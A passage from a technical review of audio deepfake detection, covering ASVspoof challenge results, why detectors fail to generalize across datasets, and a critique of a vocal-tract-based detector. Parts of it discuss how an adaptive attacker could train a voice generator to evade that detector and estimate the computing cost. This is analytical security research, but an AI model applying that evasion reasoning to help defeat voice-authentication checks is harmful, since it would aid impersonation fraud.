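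These EERs come from pooling all the replays under one threshold, so they do not show how much of the error came from unfamiliar equipment. They are also an uncertain measure of replay detection because the 2017 data contains clicks and other accidental cues.

In 2019 the organizers switched to simulated replay, using software to model the room, the distances and the playback device so that they could control each precisely. They also hid a small set of non-simulated recordings among the test files but did not count it toward the ranking. The set contained 540 genuine recordings and 2,160 replays, made in three rooms.

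| System, trained on simulated replay | EER, simulated replay | EER, real replay |
|---|---|---|
| Winning ensemble | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| Best single detector, same team | 0.52% | 19.68% |
| Second-placed ensemble | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| First baseline | 11.04% | 12.73% |
| Second baseline | 13.54% | 29.44% |

The winner's EER was less than a twenty-eighth of the first baseline's on simulated replay, but more than twice the baseline's on real replay. On real recordings, the first baseline had the lowest error of any system compared, including the five leading ensembles and the five leading single detectors. Background noise, which only the real recordings contained, is probably part of the problem. Wang and colleagues saw closer agreement between the real and simulated data in quieter rooms.

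Hanilçi and colleagues had already found that noise alone could do this much damage to detectors of synthetic speech. They trained on the clean 2015 recordings and added noise to the test recordings. Even at the mildest level they tried, where the speech had a hundred times the power of the noise, the MFCC detector's EER on known attacks rose from 0.85% to 3.57% with car noise, 7.48% with the babble of many voices and 16.43% with white noise, a steady hiss. In clean recordings, the four new attacks other than S10 in the 2015 challenge had not raised its error at all. Standard noise reduction did not help, perhaps because it adds its own processing marks.

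The 2021 organizers mainly tested whether detectors trained on simulated data would work on real recordings. Participants in the physical access task trained their detectors on the simulated 2019 data, and the organizers tested them on recordings made in nine real rooms. Every entry had a tandem cost well above the 0.12 that a perfect detector would have achieved. Detection was harder when attackers used better equipment or recorded the target from close by.

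Delgado and colleagues also built a hidden test set by simulating replays in the same real rooms, using measurements of the rooms' echoes and background noise. Although the detectors had trained on simulated data, they did worse on this set than on the real recordings, and four of the ten leading systems had costs above 0.99. The organizers think the simulation lost some of the traces that real playback leaves. The detectors had learned the output of one particular simulation and did poorly on another, so "simulated" and "real" are too coarse to describe what a detector can handle.

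### Unfamiliar genuine speech in 2021

The 2021 logical access task reused the attack algorithms of 2019 and sent the recordings through telephone networks. The winning system's EER was still only 1.32%. Results were very different in the deepfake task, which included new attacks and new sources of speech.

Before the final evaluation, teams could submit scores for a "progress" set and see how well they did without seeing the labels. Of the 33 systems, 23 had EERs below 10% on this set, and the best was below 1%. On the final evaluation set, every system was above 15%. The training and progress sets used speech only from the 2019 data. The evaluation set added genuine and fake speech from the 2018 and 2020 voice conversion contests, so it covered more than 100 attack algorithms.

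To check whether the new attacks were to blame, Delgado and colleagues recalculated the EERs with genuine and fake recordings from different sources.

| Genuine speech from | Fakes from | Winner | Second place | RawNet2 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.63% | 16.04% | 22.38% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33% | 2.41% | 6.21% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Both contests | 0.60% | 1.98% | 3.09% |
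| 2018 contest | All sources | 23.39% | 27.64% | 34.44% |
| 2020 contest | All sources | 16.98% | 19.77% | 31.48% |

When the genuine speech came from the familiar source, the detectors handled the contest fakes very well, and two of the three systems shown did better on them than on the 2019 fakes. The errors became large only when the genuine speech came from the contests. The detectors scored this speech lower than the genuine speech from 2019, often as low as fakes, because they had learned what genuine speech sounded like in only one collection.

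The low error in the third row may overstate how well the detectors work, though. All the genuine recordings in that row come from one source and all the fakes from two others, so a detector can do well by recognizing the source. The amount of silence alone separates the genuine recordings from the fakes fairly well, as the previous section showed. The type of fake still made some difference within the contest data, where the leading systems had more trouble with neural vocoders than with older vocoders or joined pieces of recorded speech.

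Detectors built on self-supervised speech models later reduced the EER on the deepfake task to 2.85%. The challenge rules would have barred them because the underlying models were trained on speech from outside the challenge. Training on a wider range of genuine speech plausibly explains the improvement, since genuine speech had caused most of the errors. But the developers of these detectors also had the published results and data to work from.

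### ASVspoof 5

The fifth challenge attracted 53 teams. Its evaluation set for stand-alone detectors contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. In the closed condition, where teams could train only on the challenge's own data, 27 teams beat the better baseline, AASIST.

The most difficult attack for these teams was A19, which used MaryTTS to join recorded pieces of speech, as S10 had nine years earlier. The easiest were A21 and A29, two modern neural text-to-speech systems that can imitate a new voice from a short sample. A likely reason is that the training attacks all used the same vocoder and A19 used none, so a detector that relied on vocoder traces would have had little evidence to use. Hanilçi and colleagues had suspected the same mismatch in 2015.

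No single system led on every attack. The top three entries in the closed condition ranked differently from attack to attack, and some that were nearly perfect on one attack did very badly on another. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors had overfitted to particular families of fakes.

In the open condition, where most of the leading teams used pretrained speech models, errors were much lower for text-to-speech, voice conversion and adversarial attacks. A19 went from the hardest attack to one of the easiest, and A28 was now the hardest, with a minDCF of 0.33. A28 used YourTTS, a voice-cloning system that anyone can download ready-trained, so an attacker would need little skill.

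The challenge also had a second track, in which teams built complete systems to reject both fakes and real people claiming to be someone else. Again, A19 was the hardest attack in the closed condition and A28 was the hardest in the open condition, so the pattern does not depend on how the organizers measured errors in the first track.

Pretraining is the obvious explanation for the change in A19. A model that has learned from very large amounts of natural speech may detect an unnatural join even if it was never trained on unit selection. The challenge results cannot confirm this, because open-condition teams could also add other data, and the winning team added its own text-to-speech output. Whatever the cause, how hard an attack was to detect depended on what the detectors had learned from, and those that overcame A19 had a different weakness.

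### The leading systems on older data

After the ASVspoof 5 challenge, the organizers invited the five leading open-condition teams to run their challenge systems, unchanged, on data from other sources, and four accepted. Systems T36 and T27 used the pretrained model WavLM, and T23 and T43 used wav2vec 2.0. Each test set had 3,000 genuine recordings and 3,000 fakes.

| System | ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2015 | ASVspoof 2019, logical access | ASVspoof 2021, logical access | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | In-the-Wild |
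|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T27 | 3.30% | 10.40% | 17.33% | 18.7% | 10.63% | 13.37% |
| T36 | 3.37% | 10.8% | 16.27% | 15.73% | 11.57% | 14.71% |
| T23 | 4.23% | 12.3% | 16.73% | 13.13% | 14.87% | 10.2% |
| T43 | 4.33% | 10.6% | 26.63% | 25.57% | 14.2% | 6.85% |

T27 had the lowest error on ASVspoof 5, but its EER was more than five times as high on the 2019 data and four times as high on In-the-Wild. T43 was the worst of the four on ASVspoof 5 and by far the worst on the 2019 data, but the best on In-the-Wild. Its error rate there was the only one below 10% that any of the four achieved outside ASVspoof 5.

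The attacks in the older sets were mostly cruder than those in ASVspoof 5. In 2015, simple detectors trained on that year's data had EERs below 1% on most of the attacks. Systems designed nine years later that used large pretrained models had an overall EER above 10% on the same database. Better synthesis cannot explain the higher error rate, because the fakes were older than the detectors.

### Harder or different?

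Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, proposed a way to measure how much of such a loss comes from data that are harder to classify and how much from data that are merely different. The method requires training the same kind of detector twice, once on the old data and once on the new. Let E(old → new) stand for the EER of a detector trained on the old data and tested on the new. The loss on moving to new data is then

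E(old → new) − E(old → old)

Adding and subtracting E(new → new) splits this into two parts:

harder = E(new → new) − E(old → old)

different = E(old → new) − E(new → new)

Suppose a detector trained on old data has an EER of 2% on old data and 20% on new data, while one trained on new data has an EER of 5% on new data. The first detector's EER rises by 18 percentage points. Three of those points come from the new data being harder, since even a detector trained on them has an EER of 5% rather than 2%. The other 15 come from training on old data instead of new.

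Müller and colleagues applied this to four detectors, always using ASVspoof 2019 as the old data. They mixed all its recordings together, ignoring the challenge's own split, and set aside a random fifth for testing, so the same attacks appeared in both training and testing. They also trimmed the silence from both ends of each recording. The table gives the results, in percentage points of EER, for RawNet2 and for a detector based on wav2vec 2.0.

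| New data | RawNet2: harder | RawNet2: different | wav2vec 2.0: harder | wav2vec 2.0: different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 recordings cut to a quarter of a second | 30.4 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | −0.6 | 15.9 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | −2.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| In-the-Wild | −6.4 | 47.0 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

The first row checks the method. A quarter of a second of speech contains much less evidence than the eight seconds the detectors normally received, so the task should become harder, and the measurement shows that it did. On the two 2021 sets and on In-the-Wild, almost all of the loss came from difference. A negative number means that the new data were easier than the old for a detector trained on them.

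The clearest failure was a small convolutional network whose EER rose by 78 points on In-the-Wild, to a level far worse than chance. The cues it had learned were reversed in the new data, so it tended to rate fake speech as more genuine than real speech.

Müller and colleagues conclude that if detectors fail mainly because new data differs from their training data, a larger network trained on the same data is unlikely to solve the problem. They contrast speech with image recognition, where an earlier study of two similar picture collections attributed about 10 points of a 15-point loss in accuracy to harder data. They note that the two detectors built on pretrained models had smaller drops in performance than the others on most of the new data.

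The method may underestimate the "harder" part, because randomly dividing a collection puts the same speakers, microphones and synthesizers on both sides. If the collection contains a shortcut, a detector trained on it will learn the shortcut and make few errors, and the collection will look easy even if its fakes are very convincing. The "different" part covers everything that changed between the two collections. In the 2021 deepfake data, much of that change was in the genuine speech, so a large "different" part does not mean that the fakes had become unrecognizable.

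### What more training data repaired

The obvious remedy for unfamiliar data is to train on more kinds of data. Wang and colleagues tried this in their 2026 account of ASVspoof 5. They trained one type of detector, based on wav2vec 2.0, on every combination of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets and tested each version on 14 collections. The table shows five of the seven combinations and some of the tests. DFADD contains fakes from diffusion models and related recent methods, Codecfake contains fakes made with neural codecs, and Sonar contains output from various speech generators. ADD 2022 comes from a Chinese contest.

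| Test data | Trained on 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | 2015 and 5 | 2019 and 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 10.68% | 2.50% | 2.01% | 2.54% | 3.06% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 6.35% | 8.13% | 8.83% | 5.54% | 3.89% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.86% | 10.55% | 12.18% | 9.06% | 11.67% |
| DFADD | 15.92% | 1.46% | 2.79% | 7.29% | 5.44% |
| Codecfake | 34.10% | 21.68% | 25.88% | 24.57% | 25.09% |
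| Sonar | 33.03% | 25.59% | 15.48% | 26.25% | 25.64% |
| ADD 2022, track 1 | 33.90% | 24.13% | 25.17% | 26.98% | 26.07% |
| Average of all 14 tests | 17.04% | 11.74% | 11.03% | 11.52% | 11.74% |

Replacing the 2019 training data with ASVspoof 5 cut the EER by three-quarters on In-the-Wild and by nine-tenths on DFADD. The detector type stayed the same, which supports the idea that the earlier losses came largely from the training data. The result also shows that In-the-Wild is not especially difficult, although many detectors have failed on it. The four leading challenge systems did much worse on it than this single detector, even though they too had the ASVspoof 5 training data. The organizers do not explain why, but tuning a system to win one challenge may make it less useful on other data.

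Adding the older training sets to ASVspoof 5 helped much less. With all three, the average was the same as with ASVspoof 5 alone. The error on ASVspoof 2019 halved, but the error on DFADD more than tripled. Adding only the 2015 data cut the error on Sonar by ten points and raised it on ASVspoof 5. When the organizers pooled all the tests under a single threshold, the best EER was 12.65%, from training on 2015 and ASVspoof 5 together, compared with 15.20% for ASVspoof 5 alone. Mixing made the scores somewhat more consistent across collections, but no combination produced a detector that worked on all of them, and the EER on Codecfake was always above 20%.

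The table also lets us roughly estimate how much of the loss on ASVspoof 5 comes from harder data and how much from different data. The detector trained on 2019 data had an EER of 6.35% on its own test set and 10.86% on ASVspoof 5, a loss of 4.5 points. Training on ASVspoof 5 instead reduced the error there only to 10.55%, so about 4.2 points of the loss come from harder data and 0.3 from different data. Müller and colleagues found the reverse for the 2021 sets, though the two calculations are not strictly comparable because the official ASVspoof tests contain attacks that are missing from their own training sets. Even so, ASVspoof 5 was difficult for this detector whichever of the two training sets it used, so different data does not explain every loss.

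More data can also be redundant. Wang and colleagues cite work in which detectors trained without repetitive or unreliable recordings performed as well as or better than detectors trained on all the data, and improved on unseen attacks.

Detectors trained on English can also get worse at catching fakes in other languages, and the ASVspoof challenges have used only English. Wang and colleagues mention adding synthetic English speech with foreign accents to the training set as one remedy. Language may partly explain the high errors on the Chinese contest data, but that contest also used low-quality audio, and the two effects can't be separated using the table.

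Tests with newer material still produce high error rates. In *VoxENES* (2026), the best detector had an EER of 28.98%. Such results depend heavily on the age of a detector's training data, and researchers still test many detectors trained on the 2019 set. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the detector trained on that set had EERs of 33% to 34% on Codecfake, Sonar and the first track of ADD 2022. Training on ASVspoof 5 lowered these to between 22% and 26%. Old training data therefore explain some of the poor results, but the detector with newer data still misjudged more than a fifth of the recordings in each collection.

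## Detecting fakes by reconstructing the vocal tract

Training on newer fakes made artifact detectors more accurate, but someone had to collect those fakes first. A detector that tested for a constraint the human body imposes on all speech might not need them. *Who Are You (I Really Wanna Know)?* (Blue, Warren and colleagues, 2022) describes one based on the vocal tract, the airway from the vocal folds to the lips. The detector estimates how wide the airway would have to be at each point to produce each sound in a recording, and flags the recording if too many of the estimates look wrong for a human. This is the clearest test so far of whether a hard-to-fake invariant can catch fake speech. The detector did very well on fakes from the generator its designers had worked with, but failed on the one commercial generator they tried.

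### The tube model

The vocal folds produce a buzz, and the shape of the airway above them determines which of the buzz's frequencies are strengthened and which are weakened. Speakers change that shape by moving the tongue, lips and jaw. To say "who", they bunch the tongue toward the back of the mouth and round the lips, while for "has" they move the tongue forward and drop the jaw.

Engineers have long approximated the airway as a row of short tubes of equal length and different widths. Where two tubes meet, part of the sound wave continues and part bounces back. If A₁ is the cross-sectional area of the tube nearer the vocal folds and A₂ that of the next tube, the reflection coefficient of the joint is

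r = (A₂ − A₁) / (A₂ + A₁)

It is 0 when the tubes are equally wide. It approaches 1 when the second tube is far wider than the first, and −1 when the second tube is far narrower.

The sampling rate of the recording fixes the length of each tube:

L = TC / 2

Here T is the time between two samples and C is the speed of sound. Sound takes exactly one sampling interval to travel down a tube of length L and back, so the echoes in the model line up with the samples in the recording. At 16,000 samples per second, T is 62.5 microseconds, and with C at 34,300 centimeters per second, L is about 1.07 cm. Blue and colleagues take the average vocal tract to be 15.5 cm long, or about 14.5 tubes, and use 15. A telephone recording with 8,000 samples per second would allow only seven or eight tubes, each twice as long, which would give a much coarser picture of the airway.

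An example with just two tubes shows how shape affects sound. Suppose each is 7.75 cm long, with the far end of the first closed at the vocal folds and the far end of the second open at the lips. The resonances, meaning the frequencies that the airway strengthens most, are the values of f that satisfy

cos(4πfL / C) = −r

| Throat area | Mouth area | r | First resonance | Second resonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
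| 4 cm² | 4 cm² | 0 | 553 Hz | 1,660 Hz |
| 2 cm² | 6 cm² | 0.5 | 738 Hz | 1,475 Hz |
| 6 cm² | 2 cm² | −0.5 | 369 Hz | 1,844 Hz |
| 4 cm² | 12 cm² | 0.5 | 738 Hz | 1,475 Hz |

A narrow throat and a wide mouth bring the two resonances closer together, roughly as in "ah", while a wide throat and a narrow mouth push them apart, roughly as in "ee".

The second and fourth rows have the same resonances although every area in the fourth is twice as large. The sound depends on r, and r depends only on the ratio of the areas. To get actual widths, one area has to come from somewhere else. Blue and colleagues set the area at the vocal folds to 3.7 cm², a textbook average, and work outward from there by turning the formula around:

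A₂ = A₁ × (1 + r) / (1 − r)

With A₁ = 2 and r = 0.5, this gives 2 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 6, as in the table. Each area is a multiple of the one before it, so an error at one joint carries over into every tube beyond it.

### From a recording to 15 areas

The detector has to work backward from the sound to the shape of the vocal tract. It first transcribes the recording and finds when each speech sound begins and ends. It then divides every word into bigrams, which are pairs of neighboring sounds. For example, "cat" contains the bigrams "k" with "a" and "a" with "t". The detector splits each bigram into three to seven overlapping windows of about 35 milliseconds, so that it also measures how the speaker moves from one sound to the next.

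For each window, the detector calculates how strong the recording is at each frequency and looks for a row of tubes that would produce the same curve. It starts with every reflection coefficient at 0, which describes a pipe of constant width. It tries raising and lowering one coefficient slightly, and keeps whichever change brings the tubes' curve closer to the recording's. It does the same for the other coefficients and repeats until the curves nearly match. The final coefficients give the 15 areas.

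These areas are inferred from the sound and can differ noticeably from the speaker's real anatomy. The model leaves out friction and the flexibility of the airway's walls. It is anatomically correct only for vowels, which make up about 38% of the sounds in English speech. Blue and colleagues apply it to consonants as well, arguing that most bigrams contain a vowel.

Different airways can also sound nearly alike. In *Vocal Tract Area Estimation by Gradient Descent*, Südholt, Cámara and colleagues (2023) fitted a similar model with 44 segments to vowels whose true tract shape they knew, and found that visibly different shapes could have very similar frequency responses. They first estimated the vocal folds' contribution to the recording and removed it. Blue and colleagues describe no such step. They fit the tubes to the spectrum of the recording as it stands, so the speaker's vocal folds, the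 microphone and any audio processing can all affect the estimated shape of the throat.

A synthesizer can therefore pass without modeling a vocal tract if it gets the spectrum right. Blue and colleagues consider the chance of this "near zero" unless the generator has anatomical constraints built in. But the generator they studied already did this for some bigrams. In the "ike" of "like", the areas estimated from its speech overlapped heavily with those of real speakers.

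The method also cannot detect replay, since a replayed voice came out of a real vocal tract. For the same reason, it may be weak against unit selection, the hardest attack of 2015, except in windows that contain a join.

### Human ranges and fitted thresholds

Blue and colleagues describe two ways of using the areas to decide whether a recording is fake. One, the range check, is trained only on genuine speech. For each bigram, window and position along the airway, it records the smallest and largest area found among real speakers. It flags a new recording if most of the recording's areas fall outside those ranges.

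The range check comes close to a pure test of an invariant, but its ranges depend on the speakers used to set them. A child, or someone with an unfamiliar accent, could fall outside those ranges. Adding more speakers would help, but it can only widen the ranges, and wider ranges let more fakes pass.

The other method, the threshold check, also needs fakes. Blue and colleagues compared genuine speech with the output of one generator and looked for areas where a single threshold separated the two with precision and recall of at least 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that get flagged. After discarding thresholds based on relatively few examples, they had 865 left, drawn from 253 bigrams. For example, a threshold of 2.1 cm² separated the real speakers from the fakes for the vowel and "t" of "out". The detector flags a recording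 if most of the areas it checks are on the fake side of their thresholds, which in the main version is always the narrow side.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice between the two methods matters. Suppose that real speakers have areas between 3 and 9 cm² for some sound and that generator A produces areas below 1 cm². A cutoff at 2 cm² perfectly separates real speakers from generator A.

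| Source | Estimated area | Range check | Threshold check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speaker | 5 cm² | Accepts | Accepts |
| Generator A | 0.5 cm² | Flags | Flags |
| Generator B | 2.5 cm² | Flags | Accepts |
| Generator C | 15 cm² | Flags | Accepts |

Generators B and C both produce areas that no real speaker in the sample had. The threshold check accepts them because their errors differ from generator A's. The check measures the body, but it is an artifact detector in that generator A's fakes determined which measurements it uses, where the cutoffs lie and which side counts as fake.

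This is also hard to reconcile with Blue and colleagues' security model, in which the defender has no access to the attacker's generator. They describe the method as needing a small set of fakes made by that generator.

They adopted the threshold check for speed. An average sentence in their data lasts 2.7 seconds and contains 25 bigrams. Analyzing all of them takes about 6.25 seconds, while analyzing only those with thresholds takes about one second. All their published accuracy figures for the detector come from the threshold check rather than the range check.

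### Results on one generator

The genuine speech came from TIMIT, an older collection of American English in which each speaker reads ten sentences. Blue and colleagues picked 300 of its 630 speakers at random. To make the fakes, they gave Real-Time Voice Cloning, a free program, about 30 seconds of each speaker's voice. The program then generated every sentence the speaker had read, which yielded 2,986 usable fakes. They chose the detector's thresholds using 51 speakers and tested it on the other 249.

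For the test, they joined all of a speaker's sentences into one long recording. They report precision of 99.9%, recall of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 2.5%, and say the detector missed only one fake. On single sentences, it caught 92.4% of the fakes.

These figures don't fit together. The test had almost exactly as many fake recordings as genuine ones, and with equal numbers the recall and the false positive rate determine the precision:

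precision = 0.995 / (0.995 + 0.025) ≈ 0.975

Counting whole speakers gives nearly the same answer. If the detector caught 248 of 249 fakes and wrongly flagged six of 249 genuine recordings, its precision was 248/254, or 97.6%. A precision of 99.9% would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%, or a test with about 25 fakes for every genuine recording. The published figures may come from different settings of the detector, or from counting sentences in one place and speakers in another. Blue and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they write that high precision keeps fakes from passing as genuine. That describes high recall, so they may have mixed up the terms.

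The false positive rate matters more than the precision in practice, because most recordings are genuine. If 5% of recordings were fake, as the ASVspoof 5 organizers assumed, about a third of the recordings the detector flagged would be genuine. Blue and colleagues accept this because a real speaker can easily confirm that a recording is authentic. That is reasonable for the case they have in mind, a newspaper checking a clip of a politician. Confirming flagged calls would be a heavier burden for a bank that takes thousands of calls a day.

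A precision of 97.6% was still a strong result, because all 249 speakers were new to the detector and its designers had needed only about 500 fakes to set the thresholds. The thresholds carried over to new speakers, but every fake came from the same program, so the test doesn't show whether they would also carry over to new attacks.

Blue and colleagues also looked at what the program got wrong. For the syllable "doh", the estimated airway of the fakes was about as wide as a drinking straw, and its width hardly changed along its length. They saw the same pattern in more than 350 bigrams. The fakes also varied less from one another than human speech does.

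Blue and colleagues take the straw-shaped throat as proof that the program ignores anatomy. The shape could equally reflect some general feature of the program's sound, such as the balance between low and high frequencies, which the fitting procedure has to express as a shape. One test would be to pass genuine recordings through the program's vocoder and see whether the reconstructed throats also come out straw-shaped. They don't report doing this.

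### The test on Lyrebird

Blue and colleagues wanted to test the detector on commercial voice generators, but most of the companies they contacted never replied, and the rest would have allowed them at most five speakers. Instead, they used nine generated clips of Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's voices that the company Lyrebird had published as marketing. They compared these with eight genuine samples from the two presidents' State of the Union addresses.

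Using the 865 thresholds, the detector failed on the nine Lyrebird clips, though Blue and colleagues don't say how many, if any, it caught. Nine clips is a tiny sample, but the failure is unlikely to be chance, because a detector that catches 92.4% of fakes from single sentences should have caught about eight of them.

Blue and colleagues then reran the selection procedure on the Lyrebird clips and the presidential speeches. All 136 bigrams that the two sets shared yielded a threshold that met the standard. With the new thresholds, the detector caught all nine clips. They conclude that Lyrebird also fails to imitate the human vocal tract, but in a different way, and that their hypothesis therefore "remains correct".

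This second step proves very little. The thresholds were chosen because they separated these clips from these speeches, and were then tested on the same clips. Each bigram has three to seven windows with 15 positions each, which gives 45 to 105 areas to choose from, so the procedure had many chances to find one that worked. Without a tenth clip that played no part in the selection, we can't know whether the new thresholds would catch anything else from Lyrebird.

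It is also suspicious that all 136 bigrams qualified, when only about a third did in the TIMIT experiment, which had far more data. If the genuine and fake recordings differ on every sound, the cause may well be something that affects every sound, such as the microphone or the hall where the presidents spoke. The fitting procedure would represent that as a difference in anatomy. Lyrebird's speech may imply impossible vocal tracts, but this comparison can't distinguish that from a difference in recording conditions.

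A defender facing an unfamiliar generator has no labeled samples from which to choose new thresholds. The range check might have helped here, because it needs no fakes. For unknown generators, Blue and colleagues suggest a similar approach, analyzing every bigram and replacing the majority vote with some other rule, but they leave that to future work. Their conclusion nevertheless describes the detector as "independent of any generator". The transfer test contradicts this claim for the version they evaluated. The claim might be true of the version they propose, but they did not evaluate it.

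### Why ASVspoof 2019 gave no test

Blue and colleagues ran the entire ASVspoof 2019 database, which includes 19 attacks, through their system. This took more than 1,400 hours of processing, but they report no detection results from the tract measurements. The speech recognition software that prepares recordings for the detector got 45% of the words wrong, and they concluded that the fakes were too robotic to transcribe. They count this as a success because the preparatory stage would have flagged such recordings as abnormal. They add that the database was meant for research on speaker verification and is unsuitable for testing deepfake detectors.

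A high transcription error gives no information about anyone's vocal tract. Blue and colleagues also don't give a separate error rate for the genuine recordings in the database, so the same filter might have rejected many of them.

Some of the attacks sound "robotic," but not all of them do. When compiling the database, Wang and colleagues had 1,145 people judge samples of the speech. For attack A10, the listeners' ratings of similarity to the target's voice did not differ significantly from those for the target's real recordings, and their ratings of naturalness differed only marginally.

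A10 also has essentially the same design as Real-Time Voice Cloning. In both, a network trained for speaker verification summarizes the target's voice, a version of the Tacotron 2 synthesizer predicts the spectrum, and a WaveRNN vocoder produces the waveform. The database therefore contained a more polished system of the same type as the one the detector had already beaten. A10 was also difficult for artifact detectors, and the challenge's two baselines had EERs of 15% and 19% on it. Separate results on A10 would have shown whether the straw-shaped throats come from this type of generator or only from one free implementation of it.

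### Attackers who know about the detector

Blue and colleagues also asked whether an adaptive attacker could train a generator to pass. They tried two approaches.

In the first, the attacker trains a neural network to imitate the tract estimator so that the network can guide a generator. Blue and colleagues trained a range of standard networks on just 16 recordings. A network that can learn the task should be able to memorize so few examples almost perfectly, with an error of around 0.00001. But the best networks leveled off at errors between 0.1 and 1, even when predicting only the first of the 15 areas. Blue and colleagues infer that imitating the estimator takes a lot of specialist knowledge.

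The network's failure to memorize 16 examples seems at least as likely to come from a fault in the training setup, since a reasonably large network can usually memorize that many examples of anything. The size of the error is also hard to interpret. If it is in square centimeters, like the areas, an average error of 0.1 would be small compared with a cutoff such as 2.1, and good enough for many attacks.

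In the second approach, the attacker adds the detector to the generator's training. Blue and colleagues modified the WaveRNN vocoder to produce a complete recording at every training step. Their software transcribed the recording, estimated the vocal tract, measured its distance from real ones and added that distance to the vocoder's loss. They timed each stage on a desktop computer with one GTX 1080 graphics card and calculated how long the full training would take.

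| Training stage | Time per pass through the data | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, start to finish | 71 seconds | 6,994 | 5.75 days |
| Modified, before the speech is intelligible | 21 minutes | first 90% | about 92 days |
| Modified, with tract comparison | 1.25 hours | last 10% | about 36 days |

The two modified stages add up to the published estimate of about 130 days, which is how long one method of attack would take on one consumer graphics card. The estimate doesn't show whether the attack would have fooled the detector, because nobody finished the training and so there was no vocoder to make fakes for the test.

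Even as an estimate of computing time, 130 days is too high. During the first 90% of training, the vocoder can't yet produce speech that the software can transcribe, so the tract comparison contributes nothing. Almost all of the 92 days spent on this stage goes to generating recordings and checking whether they are intelligible yet. An attacker could instead train the vocoder in the ordinary way for about five days, then switch on the comparison. With the 77 hours needed to measure real vocal tracts in advance, the total comes to about 45 days on the same card. Real-Time Voice Cloning comes with a trained vocoder, so the attacker could also skip the five days of ordinary training. More or faster cards would shorten the rest.

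The attack Blue and colleagues describe trains a vocoder, which can then produce any number of recordings. Yet they also say that the attacker would have to spend the 130 days again for each one, because altered recordings that fool one system rarely fool another.

More fundamentally, it is unclear whether the modified training could have worked at all. A network learns by calculating how a small change in each of its weights would change the loss. Blue and colleagues state that their detector is not differentiable from end to end, so this calculation can't pass all the way through it. If so, adding the detector's output to the loss would slow the training down without providing any information about how to change the vocoder's weights. They don't explain how their setup gets around this.

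They blame the tube equations for the problem, but later work has shown that the equations don't prevent reconstruction. Südholt and colleagues recovered the shapes of vowels using gradients calculated through the same kind of tube model, with the same formula for r. In *Reconstructing the Vocal Tract with Differentiable Acoustic Simulation*, Chen, Lee and Sitzmann (2026) extended the idea to consonants and to whole words, during which the tract moves. They solve the equations separately for each frequency, so a graphics card can handle all the frequencies at once. On a single RTX 4090, their simulator runs about 70 times faster than real time, while a conventional step-by-step simulation barely keeps up.

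The transcription and timing steps remain hard to differentiate through, but an attacker may not need them. Anyone who makes a fake knows the words in it, and many synthesizers also track when each sound begins.

Neither group was trying to fool a detector, and neither tested its method against one. The speech that Chen and colleagues reconstructed scored about 2 on PESQ, a quality scale that runs to about 4.5, so their simulator would not make a convincing voice clone by itself. An attacker would more likely use the simulator to train another generator, by penalizing output that implies an anatomically impossible throat. It is an open question what such training would require and whether the voice would still sound like the target afterward.

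Other researchers have built speech generators around the movements of the mouth. *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that infers how a speaker's tongue, lips and jaw moved and produces new speech from those movements. The system can also swap in the voice of a speaker it was never trained on. *ARTI-6* (Lee, Foley and colleagues, 2025) generates natural-sounding speech from only six vocal tract measurements derived from MRI scans. These systems weaken the argument that generators have no anatomy to constrain them. They might still fail the tract check, because a neural network turns the movements into sound and nothing forces its output to match a physically possible tube.

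The security specialist Bruce Schneier predicted in *Detecting Deepfake Audio by Modeling the Human Acoustic Tract* that the makers of deepfake generators would use the detector's own techniques to produce fakes that are harder to catch.

### Later work

Blue and colleagues published their code, but nobody seems to have published a test of the detector on newer generators. Sun and colleagues' 2026 survey cites the detector's accuracy of more than 90% on short recordings as evidence that current generators fail to reproduce the constraints of the human body. It mentions neither the Lyrebird result nor any later test. The figure comes from speech generated by one free program already available in 2019, so it can't support a claim about the generators of 2026.

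The closest follow-up is Wilkerson's *Audio Deepfake Detection using Reflection Coefficient Vocal Tract Modeling*, an undated poster from the University of Colorado. Wilkerson calculates 16 reflection coefficients for every hundredth of a second of speech and feeds them to a neural network trained on labeled genuine and fake recordings. The EER was 1.07% on ASVspoof 2015 and 0.65% on CodecFake's neural-codec fakes. A single network trained on both had an EER of 1.42%.

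These results show that reflection coefficients are enough to tell real speech from fake, at least when the classifier has trained on the same collection. They don't show that anatomical features work better than others, since ordinary spectral features had already brought the error below 1% on most of the 2015 attacks. The network is an artifact detector that takes a description of the vocal tract as a tube for its input. Wilkerson reports no test on a generator left out of training.

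Wilkerson found that airways reconstructed from fake speech were smoother than those from real speech, with smaller changes from one tube to the next. This resembles the uniform, straw-like throats that Blue and colleagues saw, even though Wilkerson's fakes came from 16 other methods of generating speech. If real airways are reliably more uneven than synthetic ones, a range check on unevenness might work where the 865 thresholds did not. Testing this would require setting the ranges from genuine speech alone, recorded on many microphones, and trying them on fakes from generators that had no part in setting them.

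## Breath, prosody, microphones and distance as evidence of a live speaker

The tube model tests only the shape of the airway. A live speaker also has to breathe, has vocal folds that never repeat a vibration exactly, blows air at the microphone and speaks from a particular distance. Researchers have built detectors based on each of these traits. Some can analyze any audio file, including an internet clip of unknown origin. Others need a microphone that the defender controls, because they rely on how the sound reached it.

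Nearly all of these detectors learn from labeled fakes, as the vocal-tract thresholds did, so they may not work on new generators even though they measure something about the body. Some of the studies didn't test this.

### Breathing

People take 8 to 14 breaths a minute when they talk or read aloud. Text-to-speech systems don't need to breathe, and developers often filter breath sounds out of the training data. In *Every Breath You Don't Take* (2024), Layton, de Andrade and colleagues reasoned that a long fake recording would contain too few breaths.

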